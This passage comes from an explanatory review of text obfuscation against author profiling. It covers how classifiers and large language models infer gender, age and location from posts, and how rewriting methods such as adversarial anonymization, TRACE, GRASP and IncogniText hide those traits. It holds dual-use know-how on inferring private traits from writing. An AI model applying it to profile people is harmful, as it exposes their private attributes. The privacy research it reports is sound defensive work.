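Retraining had much less effect for gender. The score of about 58 on TrustPilot is apparently what a profiler gets by always guessing the more common gender, so in the word-level test there was nothing left to recover. The clearest exception is PrivFill, where the fixed profiler kept about a seventh of its original advantage over 58 and the retrained one kept about half. Gender was also a weak signal in the original reviews, so a retrained profiler had less to regain.

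Retraining can make a profiler worse. On the paraphrased blogs at ε = 100, the fixed profiler scored 67.8 for gender, almost the same as on the originals, while the retrained one scored only 61.9, perhaps because noisy text may be poor training material. An attacker could test both profilers on texts by authors of known gender and keep the better one, so the higher score is the fairer measure of how well an author's gender can still be inferred.

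The strict settings that hid gender also damaged the text so badly that no author would want to post it. With noise on each word at ε = 0.1, the score for telling positive from negative reviews on TrustPilot fell from 98.5 to 48.1. The score did not vary between training runs, which suggests that the classifier gave every review the same rating. In the paraphrasing test, ε = 25 raised perplexity from 41 to 8,770.

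Looser settings preserve more of the meaning, but the formal limit then guarantees almost nothing. In the paraphrasing method, ε applies to each token (a word or part of a word) that the model generates. Even the strict setting of 25 allows a factor of e^25, or about 72 billion, per token, so the protection in that row comes from the damage to the text and not from the guarantee. Meisenbacher and Matthes found that, at ε = 100 and above, random paraphrasing with no formal guarantee could hide gender and authorship from a retrained profiler slightly better than the formally private method, with only a little less similarity to the original.

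## Obfuscation when the profiler is a large language model

Retraining a classifier on obfuscated text requires posts by many authors with known traits, but a profiler can use a large language model without any such data. The profiler puts an author's posts into a prompt that asks for the author's gender, age or location, usually along with the reasons for each answer. Researchers call this zero-shot inference because the model gets no labelled examples. Such models have learned from a large part of the public internet, so they can use facts about the world as well as differences in style.

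Suppose a woman posts "omg found my old brownies sash, it is sooo small!!" With the made-up weights from the earlier examples, "omg" adds 0.8, "sooo" adds 0.5, the exclamation marks add 0.4, and the other words add nothing. The sum is 1.7, so the word-count classifier gives "female" a probability of 0.85. If an obfuscator replaces "omg" with "dude" (−0.7) and "sooo" with "very" (−0.1), the sum falls to −0.4 and the probability falls to 0.40, so the classifier labels the author "male".

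Whoever wrote "dude found my old brownies sash, it is very small!!" evidently used to be a Brownie, a young member of the Girl Guides or Girl Scouts who wears her badges on a sash. A language model can use these facts to conclude that the writer is probably a woman, whatever slang she uses. The word-count classifier can't, because its weight for "brownies" reflects the word's usual meaning, cakes. Looking for a similar word wouldn't help much either, since the nearest neighbours of "brownies" are probably "cookies" and "cupcakes".

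In *Privacy-Personalization Trade-offs in LLMs*, Arefin and Hammad (2026) checked the tweet histories of 250 users and flagged details of personal life in 81.6% of them. They found slang or other informal language in 98.8% of the histories, but direct clues to age or other demographic traits in only 18.8%.

### How accurate the guesses are

*Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) began this line of research. In its opening example, a Reddit user complains about always getting stuck at an intersection waiting for a "hook turn". GPT-4 answered that the user came from Melbourne, where drivers use that manoeuvre. The researchers collected 5,814 comments by 520 Reddit users and tested nine models, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2, on eight traits. The best model's first guess was right about 85% of the time, and its top three guesses included the right answer 95% of the time.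 The models cost about a hundredth as much as human labellers. All nine models are now several generations old.

The 85% accuracy applies only to traits for which a patient human reader could find evidence. The researchers had no independent record of the users' traits, so they inferred them from the same comments, using subreddit names as an extra clue and a search engine for the hardest cases. Accuracy would be lower for people who reveal less about themselves.

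In *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, Zaman and Garimella (2026) instead compared a model's guesses with what people reported about themselves. They collected the complete ChatGPT histories of 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. They removed messages in which users stated traits such as age, gender or religion, then asked Llama-3.3-70B, an older model that anyone can download, to infer traits from the rest. The table shows weighted F1 scores, which average the scores for each label in proportion to how common it is.

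| Trait | Always the most common answer | Trained classifier | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.26 | 0.52 | 0.86 |
| Gender | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| Age bracket | 0.23 | 0.48 | 0.51 |

The result for country probably overstates how much the model inferred from subtle clues. As Zaman and Garimella describe it, the filter did not target statements about location, and many Brazilians revealed their country by writing in Portuguese. The reported results for men and women imply an overall accuracy of about 76% for gender, compared with 66% for always answering "male". The model was barely better than the trained classifier at inferring age.

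When the model settled on the right gender, it typically needed only the first 5% of a user's history. This is weaker evidence of skill than it seems, because a model that labels most users as men will be right about most men from the start.

A trained classifier can still do better than a zero-shot model on single short texts. Faustini and colleagues compared three zero-shot models with the language model RoBERTa, which they had trained on TrustPilot reviews to act as the type of classifier IDT was built to fool. The table shows their accuracy on individual reviews.

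| Model | Gender | Age (two groups) | Country (five) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained RoBERTa | 73.0% | 78.6% | 53.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 67.4% | 61.6% | 43.5% |
| Gemma 2, 2B | 75.9% | 47.5% | 31.1% |
| Llama 3.2, 1B | 51.9% | 30.4% | 21.4% |

Only Gemma beat the trained classifier, and only on gender. Llama's score for age is far below the 50% expected from random guessing, perhaps because it often failed to return either label. All three are small models from 2024, so today's much stronger models may match the classifier. But a short review often contains no fact that reveals the author's age or gender, so the profiler has to rely on slight differences in word use, which a classifier can learn from thousands of reviews on the same site.

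### Mistaking style for identity

Language models also rely on stereotypes. Zaman and Garimella studied 600 of the explanations that Llama-3.3-70B gave and found that the model repeatedly assumed that people who wrote about technical subjects were men, people with technical skill were Westerners, people who wrote fluent English were Americans, and people with contemporary interests were young. It labelled 165 of the 360 women as men, got the country wrong for nearly half of the Pakistanis, and correctly identified none of the 59 users aged 45 or over.

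These errors protect some people by accident and suggest that changing style can still mislead a language model. Lee (2026), in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, tested this with three students' handwritten answers to an exam question about happiness. A 17-year-old boy wrote formally that happiness has "numerous interpretations depending on the person". A 28-year-old woman wrote about having a home and a full belly, and a 45-year-old man wrote about season tickets for hockey. Six models had to match the three answers to the writers' ages and genders, so random guessing would be right a third of the time. In a separate test, the models had to estimate the ages without being given a list of options. An estimate for the 17-year-old counted as correct if it was within three years of his age or was a range that included 17.

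| Model | Answers matched correctly | Teenager's age estimated correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 94% | 26% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 33% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 63% | 17% |
| Grok 4.5 | 35% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 25% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 23% | 0% |

The three weakest models usually attributed the teenager's answer to the 28-year-old woman, with average stated confidence between 73% and 88%. A teenager who wanted to pass as an adult could probably fool them by writing formally. But a profiler can partly correct for this. When Lee added a sentence to the prompt saying that writers may adapt their style to their audience, GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy rose from 63% to 84%, though the three weakest models did not improve.

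The experiment used only three texts, so it can't show how often models make this mistake. The texts also contradicted the usual link between formality and age, which made the task unusually hard. Lee ran the tests in July 2026, and Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have released newer models since.

### Would swapping words fool a language model?

No one seems to have directly tested word substitution against a language model by giving a current model posts that a program such as TextFooler or Adv4SG had altered. Faustini and colleagues had both the altered reviews and the language models, but they attacked the trained classifiers because those were more accurate. Other studies that used language models as profilers have mostly tested programs that mask details or rewrite whole texts.

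Results for paraphrasing offer some indirect evidence about word substitution. In *You Only Anonymize What Is Not Intent-Relevant* (Shen, Xu and colleagues, 2026), the paraphraser DIPPER only lowered a language model's average accuracy on eight traits from 65.0% to 61.4%. *GRASP* (Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh, 2026) reported a somewhat larger drop, from 62.0% to 53.8%, with GLM-5 as the profiler. DIPPER changes far more words than a typical substitution program, yet the profilers kept most of their accuracy.

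The comparison isn't exact, because DIPPER has no information about which words reveal a trait. Adv4SG looks for those words, so it might lower the profiler's accuracy more with fewer changes. But it finds them with a substitute classifier. If that classifier works from word patterns, it will tend to pick out "omg" and miss the Brownies sash.

Masking names and places can be more useful, but the benefit depends on the text. Microsoft's Azure tool, which does this automatically, lowered the profiler's accuracy from 65.0% to 41.1% in Shen and colleagues' test but only from 62.0% to 61.0% in Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh's. In Shen and colleagues' test, accuracy fell from 59.3% to 10.2% for location but only from 89.0% to 78.7% for gender.

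### Adversarial anonymization

A language model can also help the author find the revealing facts. Adversarial anonymization, which Staab and colleagues introduced in a later paper, makes one model play the profiler while another rewrites the text. Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh describe a version with three steps:

1. The profiling model guesses the author's traits, explains the evidence for each guess and states its confidence.
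2. The rewriting model receives the text with these guesses and explanations, and edits the text to remove the evidence.
3. A judging model compares the new text with the original for readability, meaning and invented content.

The loop repeats until the profiling model can't infer anything more or until a fixed number of rounds is complete. One model can perform all three tasks with different prompts. The table shows how the loop might process the original Brownies post.

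| Round | Text | Possible guess and evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | omg found my old brownies sash, it is sooo small!! | Woman, high confidence: Brownies are girls |
| 2 | omg found my old scouting sash, it is sooo small!! | Woman, low confidence: "omg" and "sooo" |
| 3 | found my old scouting sash, it's tiny | No clear evidence |

"Scouting" is less specific than "brownies" but still roughly true. Choosing words by vector similarity would be unlikely to produce this replacement, but a language model can find it because the explanation identifies the fact to hide.

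Shen and colleagues ran the method on Reddit-style texts with DeepSeek-V3.2, an older model than the DeepSeek V4 that Lee tested. The table shows how often a language model then guessed each trait correctly.

| Trait | Original | After adversarial anonymization |
|---|---|---|
| Place of birth | 54.9% | 9.9% |
| Location | 59.3% | 16.3% |
| Occupation | 57.4% | 23.1% |
| Age | 50.0% | 32.9% |
| Relationship status | 75.7% | 44.6% |
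| Education | 76.5% | 52.0% |
| Income | 73.6% | 67.9% |
| Gender | 89.0% | 74.8% |

The rewriting model can hide a city by replacing its name with "a city", but clues to gender are often spread through the whole text. The drop in gender accuracy from 89.0% to 74.8% removes a little over a third of the profiler's advantage over random guessing.

Rewriting every clue can defeat the purpose of a post. Someone asking for advice about maternity leave can't hide that she is pregnant. Shen and colleagues' own program, IntentAnony, therefore first infers the post's purpose and keeps the traits needed for it. It protected writers about as well as ordinary adversarial anonymization (the profiler's average accuracy was 35.3% against 36.5%), and its utility score was much higher, at 0.92 against 0.79. Part of that score measures word overlap with the original, which favours programs that change less.

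### Telling the rewriter which words matter

TRACE, from *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs*, adds word-level information to the loop. It uses attention scores from an older model, Llama 2 7B. These scores measure how much weight the model puts on each piece of the text just before it answers a question about the author. A word's score is the sum of its pieces' scores. If the model splits "brownies" into "brown" and "ies", with scores of 0.12 and 0.09, the word scores 0.21. The rewriting model then receives a list of the highest-scoring words and a step-by-step explanation of how a profiler could infer the trait.

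The researchers compared TRACE with ordinary adversarial anonymization on synthetic comments, which either GPT-3.5 Turbo or GPT-4o rewrote. The table shows average accuracy over eight traits for three profilers, all of which now have successors.

| Profiler | Original | Ordinary, GPT-3.5 | TRACE, GPT-3.5 | Ordinary, GPT-4o | TRACE, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 67.6% | 37.1% | 26.9% | 27.1% | 25.1% |
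| GPT-4o | 71.2% | 39.1% | 28.4% | 25.7% | 26.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.4% | 37.7% | 33.9% | 26.3% | 23.8% |

TRACE helped the weaker rewriting model considerably but made little difference to GPT-4o, which could apparently find most of the evidence without a word list. On a second collection of synthetic comments, however, TRACE improved GPT-4o's results by five to nine points.

The rewritten texts also protected their authors against models not involved in the rewriting. When GPT-4o rewrote the texts, Gemini 2.5 Pro was no better at profiling than the other models. TextFooler's changes transferred poorly by comparison, probably because removing a fact hides it from every profiler, while a word swap may exploit a weakness of one classifier.

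TRACE protected privacy better than the ordinary method but scored lower on utility. With GPT-3.5 Turbo as both rewriter and profiler, its utility score was 80.8 out of 100, compared with 91.7 for the ordinary method. Leaving out the word list raised TRACE's score to 86.8 but also raised the profiler's accuracy from 26.9% to 31.4%. Some of TRACE's privacy advantage may therefore come from changing the text more.

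For gender alone, TRACE lowered the accuracy of Llama 2 13B from 79.2% to 52.8%. The remaining accuracy is close to chance for a trait with two labels, although the paper treats it as a weakness of anonymization. Llama 2 is a weak profiler by current standards, and the figure seems to come from only 53 texts. Some defences instead make the profiling model refuse or answer wrongly, which can lower accuracy much further but leaves the evidence in the post for other profilers.

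### Training a small model to do it privately

An author who sends a draft to a company's language model for anonymization reveals the original to that company. GRASP avoids this by training Llama 3.1 8B, which can run on the author's own computer. The model first learns from examples of texts that GPT-4o rewrote by adversarial anonymization. It then produces eight rewrites of each text, and a frozen copy of the model acts as profiler and judge. Training makes the model more likely to produce rewrites that score above the average of the eight.

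The score, or reward, combines privacy and utility:

privacy = 0.7 × (1 − share of traits still guessed) + 0.3 × (1 − average confidence)

reward = 0.9 × privacy + 0.1 × utility

A rewrite gets −1 if its utility is below 0.55, or if its length is less than half or more than twice that of the original. These limits stop the model from hiding everything by deleting the text. Four invented rewrites of a post that reveals two traits show how the formula works.

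| Rewrite | Traits still guessed | Average confidence | Utility | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 of 2 | 0.8 | 0.95 | 0.46 |
| B | 1 of 2 | 0.4 | 0.85 | 0.56 |
| C | none | – | 0.60 | 0.96 |
| D | none | – | 0.50 | −1 |

Rewrite B ranks above A because it makes the profiler less certain, even though it hides no more traits. Without this partial credit, the model learned to leave texts almost unchanged. Rewrite C ranks first by a wide margin despite its low utility, because utility counts for little once it is above the minimum.

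The published results show the same preference for privacy. Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh tested GRASP on 723 synthetic comments, with GLM-5 as both profiler and judge. The utility score is the average of readability, meaning and freedom from invented content.

| Method | Accuracy, eight traits | Accuracy, gender | Utility | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original text | 62.0% | 88.3% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
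| Adversarial anonymization, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 36.5% | 59.0% | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| GRASP, best balance | 26.0% | 41.7% | 0.82 | 0.61 |
| GRASP, most private | 19.5% | 25.0% | 0.68 | 0.42 |

GRASP hid more than Claude Haiku 4.5 but lost more of the meaning. Its utility score looks respectable mainly because its rewrites were almost perfectly readable. On 500 harder texts, in which context revealed personal information, GRASP lowered the profiler's accuracy from 78.1% to 37.9%, with a score of 0.48 for preserving meaning. Claude Haiku 4.5 lowered it to 45.4%, with a score of 0.68. An author who wants to keep a post's meaning might prefer Claude's version.

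Some traits remained exposed. At the balanced setting, the profiler's accuracy rose from 56.1% to 60.7% for income and from 32.1% to 50.0% for place of birth, although the 50.0% figure may rest on very few cases. Its 25.0% accuracy for gender is hard to interpret, because it may have guessed wrong or often declined to guess. Language models playing invented people wrote the comments, and another language model may find the clues in them more easily than those in real posts.

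GRASP costs about 1% as much to run as GPT-4o, but each full round takes 13.8 seconds, and the tests allowed up to five rounds. *Adaptive Text Anonymization* (Loiseau, Sileo and colleagues, 2026) improves the local model's instructions without changing the model itself. Its program starts with a one-sentence prompt, has a model propose revisions, and keeps those that score better for privacy and utility. The program can therefore find different instructions for the same model to use on, say, medical cases and Reddit comments.

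### Disguising a fact or removing it

GRASP's reward penalises every confident guess about a trait, including wrong ones. Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh also trained a version that penalised only correct guesses. It learned to reword clues just enough to mislead the small model acting as profiler, but the much stronger GLM-5 could recover some of them. On the harder texts, GLM-5's accuracy was 43.0% against this version and 37.7% against the standard version under the same conditions.

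This is probably the closest evidence on whether a disguise that fools a weak model will also fool a strong one. The evidence is mixed, since 43.0% is still far below the 78.1% for the original texts. The version that disguised clues also had a higher utility score (0.84 against 0.77), so lighter editing may explain part of the difference in privacy.

*IncogniText* (Frikha, Walha and colleagues, 2025) deliberately misleads the profiler by picking a false value for the trait and having a model rewrite the text to suggest that value. It stops as soon as the profiling model predicts the wrong value. For the Brownies post, it might write "found my old cub scouts sash", since most people associate the Cub Scouts with boys. This is more convincing than replacing "omg" with "dude", but it makes the post untrue.

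On 525 synthetic conversations, IncogniText lowered average accuracy from 71.2% to 7.2%, while the researchers' version of adversarial anonymization lowered it to 43.2%. IncogniText, which plants false clues, also needed fewer rounds on average (1.3 against 1.9). Its utility score was lower, at 92.2 out of 100 against 98.8, partly because the judging model counted the false clues as invented content. On 196 real Reddit posts and comments, IncogniText lowered accuracy from 73.0% to 12.8%, with a utility score of 87.5.

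The 7.2% accuracy seems to come from a run in which Phi-3-small did both the rewriting and the final profiling, which is the easiest case for the obfuscator. When other models did the rewriting, accuracy was between 13.5% and 15.4%, so the false clues worked well across models. The tested models all date from 2024, and current models may be better at detecting a clue that doesn't fit the rest of the post.

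Planting false clues about gender may be open to label inversion, as Adv4SG's changes are. Frikha and colleagues report that the program removed at least 90% of the correct guesses for every trait except income, so most of the profiler's guesses about gender after the text was changed may have been the opposite label.
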